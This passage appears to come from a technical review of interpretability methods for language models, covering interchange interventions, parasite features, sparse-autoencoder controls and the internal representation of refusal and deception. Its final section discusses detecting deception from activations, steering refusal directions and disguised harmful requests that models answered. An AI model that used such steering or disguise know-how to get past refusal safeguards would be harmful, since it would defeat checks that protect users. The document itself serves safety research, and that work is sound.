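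Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 using sentences that mention Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier research had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to this task. Another possible explanation is that the layer contains two copies of the information whose effects always cancel out. The researchers think this is possible in one layer but implausible in general, because by their argument such directions should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate a feature. They do not reject swaps altogether, and in the same task they found a direction that they consider faithful, after checking separately how the model uses it.

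Wu and colleagues accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion". Activations vary with the input, and some of that variation can fall in the null space of the next matrix, so a perfectly good representation can lie partly in it. They show this with Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where an input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Both sides agree that (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that lies in the null space and checks whether the effect survives. For (0, 0, 1), that leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along the full direction gives an output of 5, but a swap along the shortened one gives only 1.8, so the test would classify the right direction as an illusion.

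This counterexample depends on the length of the shortened direction. If we scale it back to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the swap gives 5 again. They write that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here scaling removes it. Their broader criticism of the test still holds, because neither version can tell the right direction from the illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, in this network. The scaled version gives 5 for both, and the unscaled version gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, which makes it look better than the right one.

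Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swaps in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while the model gets about 92 per cent of the original sentences right. Wu and colleagues would call this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the relative fall in the difference between two logits, which can be near 50 per cent without changing any answer. In the factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer.

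These criticisms weaken the claim that illusions are common in GPT-2, but they do not show that a successful swap identifies a variable the model uses. The two-coordinate example also does not depend on a dormant direction.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues build on this point by defining a discriminative direction as one that separates inputs with a property from inputs without it, with a gap between the two groups. A steering direction changes the output predictably when the state moves far enough along it. A parasite feature uses a discriminative direction to move the state along a steering direction, although the two directions are causally independent in the model. The steering direction can be fully active in normal use, as n is, and the discriminative direction may serve another purpose, so Wu and colleagues' defence of null-space directions doesn't settle the matter.

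The definition of "causally independent" remains partly informal. Sutter and colleagues suggest that directions should usually qualify if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along one does not shift the other's threshold.

Their first experiment uses a rule that no competent model should follow. They trained a swap in Pythia 1B to make the verb singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones, although every subject was singular. The swap worked on held-out test sentences.

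The second experiment is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might add the last digits, carry the ten, and add one to the sum of the first digits. If we replace this carry with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, and the researchers found a plane in its activations where swaps usually had the predicted effect.

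Three checks suggest that this is a parasite:

- When the researchers moved prompts to points all over the plane, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For ordinary number agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce their own verbs.
- Removing the plane lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1.
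- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent success.

The last check is the most convincing. Ordinary addition has no step in which a carry changes the answer by 7, so success with 10 is little evidence of how the model adds. The ablation is weaker evidence, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Together, the results are evidence against one proposed location for the carry, but the researchers note that the model may still compute a carry and represent it nonlinearly.

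A further experiment shows that testing on new examples does not rule out parasites. The researchers trained a swap on reviews such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant", so that the review's topic (entertainment or food) controlled whether Llama judged the sentiment positive or negative. The swap still multiplied the odds of the target judgement by about 37 on reviews with nouns and adjectives that were not used in training.

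### How much freedom the method has

These results depend on which linear maps the search may use. Swapping one coordinate always has the form

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source states, r is the direction that the method reads and w is the direction it writes. A rotation, the usual choice in DAS, requires r and w to be equal. A general invertible linear map requires only that r · w = 1.

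In the two-coordinate example, a rotation can change n by at most 1, so no rotation could flip the verb if n started at −1.5. A general map can read r = (1, 0) and write w = (1, 1), which changes n by 2 and flips the verb. With w = (1, λ), the change is 2λ, which we can make as large as we like by increasing λ.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a general linear map can produce a parasite whenever the discriminative and steering directions both exist and each group is clustered tightly enough along the discriminative direction. For rotations, they need stricter conditions, including that the gap between the groups is large compared with the range of states along the steering direction.

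Most of their experiments use a compromise, a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates. This addition was enough to control the carry, which rotations alone had failed to do. On the gender task, it also did better than rotations alone in Pythia and Qwen2 1.5B, but rotations did equally well in GPT-2 Medium, where they raised the odds of the target verb by a factor of about 13 at the best layer. Allowing only rotations therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

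At the other extreme, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible map. It proves that almost any network then implements almost any algorithm for its task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different states, and that every output is reachable from some state in each layer. A flexible enough map can in effect identify the input from the state it produces and arrange for each swap to end in a state that produces the desired output.

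In practice, a map can align the algorithm with a network that cannot solve the task. On the sentences about Mary and John, the researchers used invertible neural networks as maps and reached 100 per cent success on Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. When they used linear maps on a model with 410 million parameters, success roughly followed the model's progress on the task during training.

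The dilemma in the paper's title is that an analyst who allows only linear maps may miss a feature that the model represents nonlinearly, while one who allows any map can find whatever they look for. There is no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. Testing on new inputs helps, because the nonlinear maps failed on test sentences with names absent from training, but the parasite in the sentiment task passed that kind of test.

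### What a reconstruction term rules out

Unlike these searches, guided factorizations have to reconstruct the activations, and most of them never train a direction for its effect on the model's output. An SAE's encoder is just a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it has far less capacity to memorise inputs than an invertible network. The nonlinear result would apply more directly to an SAE with a deep encoder.

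The linear results apply more closely to SAEs. An SAE latent reads one direction with its encoder and writes another with its decoder, so it is as flexible as a general linear map rather than limited to a rotation.

To see how much reconstruction limits this freedom, let the states (±1, ±0.5) all occur equally often. A single component at angle θ from the g axis leaves an average squared error of

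0.25 + 0.75 · sin²θ.

The pure gender direction has the lowest error, 0.25. An even mixture, at 45°, has an error of 0.625, so the reconstruction loss strongly penalizes it. But just above 15°, where the swap starts to flip the verb, the error is only 0.30, and a modest reward for steering could outweigh that small increase. An analyst who tries many components and keeps the one that steers best applies a similar but weaker pressure.

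With two components, reconstruction offers no protection at all. If coefficients can have either sign, then

(g, n) = g · (1, 1) + (n − g) · (0, 1)

holds exactly. The first coefficient is a perfect detector of gender. Replacing its value −1 with the source's value 1 adds (2, 2) to the base, which makes the verb plural. This dictionary therefore has no reconstruction error, detects its concept perfectly and steers the output, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. A sparsity penalty does favour the faithful dictionary, with an average L1 cost of 1.5 compared with about 2.4, but whether that is enough depends on its weight relative to the other losses.

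Correlated data can produce the same kind of component without any reward for steering. In the earlier example of deception and secrecy, both the difference in means and a decorrelated reserved latent could end up as the mixture d + 0.6s. Suppose the model represents both properties but bases its refusals only on secrecy. The latent would then detect deception by reading d and change refusals by writing s. It would pass a detection test on new texts and a steering test, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model refuses because it detects deception.

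## Testing whether a guided component belongs to the model

A component that detects deception in new texts and changes the model's refusals can still be a mixture of deception and secrecy, so neither its detection score nor its effect on refusals means much by itself. The analyst also needs baselines that show how the same procedure scores when there is nothing to find. She can get these by assigning labels arbitrarily, using an untrained version of the network, or leaving the labels out. For a component's effect on the output, the natural baseline is the effect of swapping the whole activation.

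### Arbitrary labels

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure. If each example gets its own random label, no method can predict the labels of new examples, so the held-out score falls to chance. This control therefore detects only components that memorised their training examples, such as the empty one that a large label weight can produce.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter version. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tag 17. These tags are meaningless, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences by recognising each word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity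 is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy of 97.3 per cent is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network of the same size did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

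Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to recognise. An analyst who places a guided component at the layer where it detects the concept best could be misled in the same way.

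For a deception component, the equivalent control gives each topic or speaker a random label, such as "deceptive" for all texts about cars and gardening, and tests on new texts about the same topics. If the procedure learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score on the real labels may also come from topics.

The random labels should preserve whatever pattern a suspected shortcut would use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate successful from failed hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but they could do so by recognising a state's position and predicting that position's success rate. The researchers therefore built a control by shuffling the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves every position's success rate. The probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average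 of 0.28 on Llama and 0.26 on Qwen, so they use information besides position.

The kind of shuffle matters. Suppose that half of an analyst's texts are emails, 80 per cent of them deceptive, and half are chats, 20 per cent of them deceptive. A component that detects only the format is right 80 per cent of the time. If she shuffles all the labels and retrains, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, so the original component looks selective by 30 points. If she shuffles within emails and within chats, accuracy stays at 80 per cent and the 30-point gap disappears, but she can do this only if she has already thought of format as a possible explanation.

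Two papers criticise the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, that there is no good reason to penalise memorisation, and that an overly simple probe can miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when a random model replaces the trained one. The baseline therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

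Both objections matter for ranking probes, but an analyst with a deception component can use the control for a narrower purpose. If her procedure learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence for deception, whether because the procedure is too flexible or because topics are too easy to read from the activations. Barez and colleagues likewise treat low selectivity as inconclusive. High selectivity doesn't rule out an unidentified confound, and it isn't evidence about whether the model uses the component.

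### A network with random weights

A procedure can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced the weights of every matrix, including the token embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

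A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially for larger networks. They were near chance only for a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

The control suggests that the scores come from latents that fire on a single word, which are easy to describe. Even in a network with random weights, the word "bomb" enters as the same vector every time, and later layers don't erase it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts, while latents in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

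For a guided component, the control applies the same procedure, with the same labels, to a randomised copy of the model. If a latent for harmful requests detects them equally well in the copy, the words alone are enough for the task, and the detection score is not evidence of anything the model learned. The trained model may still use such a latent, and equal scores are not evidence against that. A higher score on the trained model shows only that training made the concept easier to read from the activations.

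Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

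| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The milder restriction allows more learning than it seems to. A direction with similarity 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that start. So the results are better evidence that the usual scores are insensitive than that SAEs learn nothing.

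The same control would also be useful for a reserved latent. AlignSAE's binding loss acts only on the coefficients, so a reserved latent could reach about the same binding accuracy even if its decoder direction stayed random. Only a test like AlignSAE's swaps would show that the direction was random.

### Looking for the component without labels

If the model represents deception along some direction, an unguided dictionary may contain that direction too. The analyst should look for it in a dictionary trained without the labels. Free latents trained beside a reserved one are a poor substitute, because a decorrelation loss may have pushed the concept out of them.

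*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* makes the comparison precise. All vectors that a dictionary can build with nonnegative coefficients form its cone. Given a labelled direction v and a dictionary D with one direction per column, the researchers look for

α = argmin over α ≥ 0 of ‖v − Dα‖² + λΣᵢαᵢ.

If Dα comes close to v with only a few nonzero coefficients, the unguided dictionary has recovered the concept. Coverage summarises the result for many concepts as the total squared length of the rebuilt vectors Dα divided by that of the labelled directions v.

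Coverage alone is a bad measure. The researchers compared trained TopK SAEs with random ones on image models, using the concept directions of a concept bottleneck model as the labelled set. They also measured R², the share of variance in the labelled concept scores that a linear map can predict from the SAE's coefficients.

| Image model and data | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
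|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, bird photographs | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, bird photographs | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries have better coverage than the trained ones every time, because their directions are spread across the whole space instead of concentrated where the activations lie. With 2d random directions in d dimensions, there is a 50% chance that nonnegative combinations can produce every vector. With ten per cent more directions, they almost always can once d is in the hundreds. SAEs for language models often have 16 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions. Without a limit on the number of latents, a random dictionary would therefore "recover" any direction, including one that is only an artifact of the labels.

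R² gets the order right, but a random SAE still reaches 0.85 on the birds. High coverage also doesn't mean that any single latent matches the concept. For example, the unit vectors at 60 degrees above and below (1, 0) add up to (1, 0), so they cover it completely although neither is close to it. The informative measure is how many latents the analyst needs compared with a random dictionary of the same size. By that measure, the SAE trained on chats recovered the small Qwen model's refusal direction, and the one trained on web text did not.

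Failure to recover a component is much weaker evidence, because unguided dictionaries miss features that are known to exist. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 directions were active at once, and some were active far more often than others. All four kinds of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A deception component that no unguided dictionary contains could therefore be an artefact of the labels, or it could be a real feature that is rare. Finding rare features was a main reason for guiding the search.

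### Changing one property of the input

An analyst can compare when latents are active instead of comparing their directions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* treats each latent as on or off for each image and looks for the latents that best reproduce a human annotation. It first picks the latent with the highest F-score, then removes the images that this latent accounts for and picks another for the rest. The main experiments use up to three latents, and the search stops early if another latent doesn't improve the match. The group counts as active on an image if any of its latents is active. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

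Even a good match can come from a property that accompanies the concept. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute changed, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked the results by hand. Their second score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the new attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the old attribute. Suppose that the latents for "spotted" are active on 20 per cent of the originals and 70 per cent of the edited images, and those for "plain" drop from 80 to 50 per cent. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

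Both measures clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations, and the score for edited images fell to almost zero without training. Three established measures did not do so consistently, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the annotations better as dictionary size increased up to 2,048 latents, but their response to edited images peaked at a small dictionary size and then dropped sharply. Larger dictionaries apparently contained more latents that fit the annotations by chance.

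Edited pairs can reveal the confound that shuffled labels and held-out texts miss. If a supposed deception component actually detects question marks, it won't respond when only the honesty of a statement changes. Such pairs are hard to make because rewriting a lie as a truthful sentence also changes its content. One can instead keep the sentence and change the context. For example, "The shop is closed" is a lie if the speaker has just been told that it is open, and an honest statement otherwise.

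In the annotation study, all the SAEs also scored well below probes trained on the same image representations, so the representations contained attribute information that no small group of latents captured. This is another reason not to treat a missing latent as proof that a concept came from the labels rather than the model.

### Comparing a part of the state with the whole

Editing the input shows what a component responds to, but testing whether the model uses the component requires an interchange intervention. Analysts usually treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that it does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this inference can be badly wrong when the intervention uses a learned direction.

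They use the effect of copying the whole state at the same place as a reference. Copying everything involves no training, so its effect on the output is one that the network itself produces. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and w the gradient of the output measure, here the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, which means treating the rest of the network as linear over this change, the effects are

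- whole state: w · Δ
- one unit direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to exactly w · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

Suppose the states for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output weights the state by w = (1, 1), so it depends on both coordinates. Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only along the concept's direction, (1, 0). The largest effect, 1.207, comes from swapping along a wrong direction, the one halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees. That swap also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. Swapping along the perpendicular direction as well would undo this movement and add an effect of −0.207.

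For a single pair, or for pairs that share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. In the example θ is 45 degrees. At the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers, and at that angle a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

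Distributed alignment search (DAS) tends to find such directions, because its usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises. The researchers trained DAS at this last state in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as changing the input, since nothing else reaches the output. The learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. The researchers then started from the same directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error with the whole state's effect as the target. The median distance from that target was 3.0 per cent.

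This shows where the excess comes from, but it does not mean that the second loss finds the right direction. In the example with two coordinates, the direction (1, 1)/√2 also has an effect of exactly 1, even though it writes to the second coordinate. An effect that matches the whole is therefore necessary for a component to be faithful, but not sufficient.

Deeper in the models, one place in one layer usually carries only part of the effect, so the researchers measured the reference at each place. In six small models, DAS significantly exceeded it at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output, usually only slightly, even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Much of the excess came from attention, because a learned direction can make later tokens attend to a place they would otherwise mostly ignore.

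CausalGym ranks seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS scored highest, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of copying the whole state, depending on model size. However, the benchmark's released code swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which affected 19 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this, difference in means and probes came close to the whole-state score on those tasks, and only DAS remained clearly above it. DAS did less well on selectivity, which CausalGym had measured before this correction using a control with arbitrary labels. On that measure, the median ratio of DAS to whole-state copying was above 1 only for the two smallest of nine models.

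Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned component:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever brings out more of its effect.
2. Report the component's effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
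3. If the whole state has no clear effect, do not take the component's effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

At every step, they also repeat the swap with all attention patterns held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. The table shows the results of the check for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Each effect is given as a multiple of the effect of changing the whole input.

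| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

"Sweet" ranks above "cherished" in the whole-state column at these layers, although the learned directions alone would suggest that "cherished" matters more.

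The reference would also have caught the swap that made a verb depend on the subject's gender, because copying the whole state left that verb singular. But the reference needs well-matched pairs. If a deceptive text and an honest one also differ in topic, copying the whole state transfers the topic too, so the reference no longer measures deception alone. Copying the whole state also can't serve as a reference when a good edit should change only one attribute of a city, because it transfers the other attributes too.

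The comparison is even more important for SAE latents than for DAS, because their separate reading and writing directions don't limit the size of the effect. The effects of individual latents also need not add up to the effect of the whole.

### Supervised dictionaries on a known circuit

All these tests are easier to interpret when we already know how the model does the task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used one such task, GPT-2 small's completion of the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible. Some detect which name occurs twice and where it appears, and others then copy the remaining name.

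That account supplies three attributes for every sentence: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order in which the two names first appear. For each value of each attribute, the researchers averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation a is then approximately

a ≈ ā + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order),

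where ā is the overall average. Each activation thus has only three active features. The attributes vary independently in these sentences, so one attribute's average doesn't absorb another, as happened with deception and secrecy. Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression for data where attributes are correlated. They also prove that, with unlimited data, the features of an attribute shrink to zero if the activations contain no linear trace of it.

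They then put this dictionary through three tests.

- For approximation, they replaced the activations with the three-feature versions and checked whether the model could still do the task. They also removed what the features explain, kept the rest, and checked whether performance fell as far as it does when the average replaces the whole activation.
- For control, they changed one attribute by subtracting one feature and adding another. They compared the model's answer with its answer after copying the activation from a sentence that really had the other value.
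- For interpretability, they checked how well the inputs that activate a feature match an attribute, and whether the feature affects the output accordingly.

The supervised dictionary did well on approximation, and its edits agreed with copying the real activation more than 80 per cent of the time. For the repeated name, agreement was often high even without an edit, so that part of the result is less informative. A feature defined by a label matches that label automatically, so the researchers tested interpretability by breaking the attention scores down into interactions between pairs of features. Most interactions were near zero, and the large ones were those expected from the known circuit.

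SAEs did worse on the same tests. With SAEs trained on the task's sentences, changing up to six latents could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect. As a baseline, the researchers also trained SAEs with random, frozen directions on the task's sentences. These controlled the model much less well than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, and about as well as those trained on web text. Testing how well SAEs control the model therefore reveals a difference that was largely absent from the standard scores in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison.

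This was possible because the circuit was already known, so the researchers knew which attributes to label, where in the model to look, and what each edit should do. They stress that the choice of attributes is crucial, since many choices approximate the activations poorly. Someone studying deception usually has no known circuit to work from. If a dictionary built from their labels fails, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept or they labelled the wrong attributes.

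The study also shows that an unguided dictionary can miss something the model uses. One attention head uses both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either changes its contribution by about the same amount. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs trained there had latents for many individual recipients but for few repeated names. The supervised feature vectors for the recipient were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the recipient features from the activations and trained again, the SAEs had latents for more of the repeated names, and subtracting more increased the number. An analyst whose guided component has no counterpart in an unguided dictionary can likewise subtract the stronger concepts she can label, train a new dictionary without labels, and check whether the missing component appears.

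## What has been extracted for refusal and deception

How well an analyst can apply these tests depends on how well the behavior can be labeled. Anyone can tell from an answer whether the model refused, but not whether it deceived, because deception depends on what the model internally represented as true and what it was trying to bring about. Research on refusal has therefore progressed further than research on deception, although refusal labels are noisier than they look.

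### Harm and refusal as separate representations

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) starts from a 2024 finding that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in many open chat models. Researchers usually compute this direction as a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts of each kind. Because the prompts are labeled by harmfulness, the direction represents refusal only to the extent that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

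*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* separates harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The researchers compared hidden states at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states for harmful requests were close together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, the states grouped instead by whether the model refused.

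The second grouping could also mean that the model had misclassified how harmful the exceptions were. The researchers therefore appended a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because "No" also resembles the start of a refusal, so the refusal direction might favour that word regardless of whether the model represents the prompt as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and that the structure is similar across five model families.

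SAE latents divide in a similar way, according to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers took the latents most similar to the refusal direction and ranked them by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the first word of the answer. Seven latents in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B were selected for every category. The researchers call these refusal latents, and those selected for only some categories harm latents. Intervening on the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Intervening on a random set of latents 100 times as large reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent.

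This is evidence that harm acts on refusal, but the labels "harm" and "refusal" depend mainly on how often a latent recurs across categories. A latent for harm in general would recur in every category and so be labeled a refusal latent. The control is also too weak, because Yeo and colleagues chose the harm latents for their similarity to the refusal direction. Changing them therefore moves the residual stream along that direction, and the refusal latents in later layers may only be responding to that shift. Random latents equally similar to the refusal direction would be a better control.

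Lee and colleagues looked for causes of refusal in earlier layers. On three hand-written prompts that Gemma 2 2B normally answers, they computed how strongly each latent in layer 5 influences the refusal direction in layer 15. For a prompt requesting a strategy for hugging a person, the most influential latent was one for sexual content. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, the top latents included one for infectious disease. Adding such a latent made the model refuse and give the topic as its reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that three prompts chosen to lie near the border of refusal are limited evidence, but the results suggest that a prompt's topic can help cause a refusal as well as confound the data.

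### What a "refused" label mixes

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of questions that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful requests and 93 per cent of harmless ones. Refusal rates this high can hardly distinguish one direction from another, but the wording of the refusals differed. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human, and directions from incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion.

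Among SAE latents, Joad and colleagues found a small core shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to certain topics or styles. They selected these latents by how much more often each fired on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. That comparison leaves out the model's mistakes, but it also leaves harm and refusal perfectly correlated. Suppose three latents fire at these rates:

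| Latent for | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless but alarming, refused | Harmless but alarming, answered | Ordinary, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Violent topic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the harmless pool contains only ordinary requests, all three latents score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an analyst could call any of them a refusal latent. The middle columns distinguish them using cases such as a question about how to kill a computer process, which sounds violent but is harmless.

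Yeo and colleagues' classifiers illustrate the ambiguity with real data. The researchers trained them on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, then tested them on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. On Llama, a classifier trained on raw activations classified 97 per cent of these requests as harmful, while one trained with the same labels on the refusal latents classified 66 per cent as harmless. Yeo and colleagues count "harmless" as the right answer because they want to detect refusal, but someone who wanted to detect harm would prefer the first classifier.

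The ranking by Yeo and colleagues could also favor latents that track wording rather than refusal. It uses the word "I" as the sign of a refusal, since many refusals begin that way, so a latent for starting a sentence with "I" could rank highly. Restricting the candidates to latents near the refusal direction makes this less likely.

### Guidance from behaviour

An analyst can also label the model's behaviour instead of labelling concepts. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort inputs into classes by the model's behaviour and look for the few concepts that separate those classes. In their main example, a model reads a biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, and it answers yes more often for male accountants than for female ones. This gives four classes: high earners, medium-earning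 men, medium-earning women and low earners. Changing only an accountant's gender moves them between the two medium-earning classes, and changing only a male lawyer's occupation to accountant moves him into the class of medium-earning men.

The method trains an encoder that turns the final layer's activation into a short vector z with one number per concept. One loss requires z to predict the behaviour class c, with probabilities proportional to exp(w_c · z). As with reconstruction error in a factorization, this leaves the individual axes undetermined. A second loss adds the sparsity assumption that, for certain pairs of classes, changing one concept is enough to switch between them. For classes k and l, it searches for examples that minimise

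‖z(x_l) − z(x_k) − δ_kl‖²,

where δ_kl has a single nonzero entry. An encoding that mixed gender with occupation would do badly, since a change of gender alone would then alter both entries. The vectors δ together must cover every axis. If the assumptions hold, Goyal and colleagues prove, the method recovers the true concepts except for their order and scale.

On synthetic data with two or three concepts, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without the second loss. On Llama 3.1 8B's activations for real biographies, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for prediction alone and 0.51 for the two most predictive latents of an SAE. But the researchers simulated the behaviour in this test, so the sparsity assumption was guaranteed to hold.

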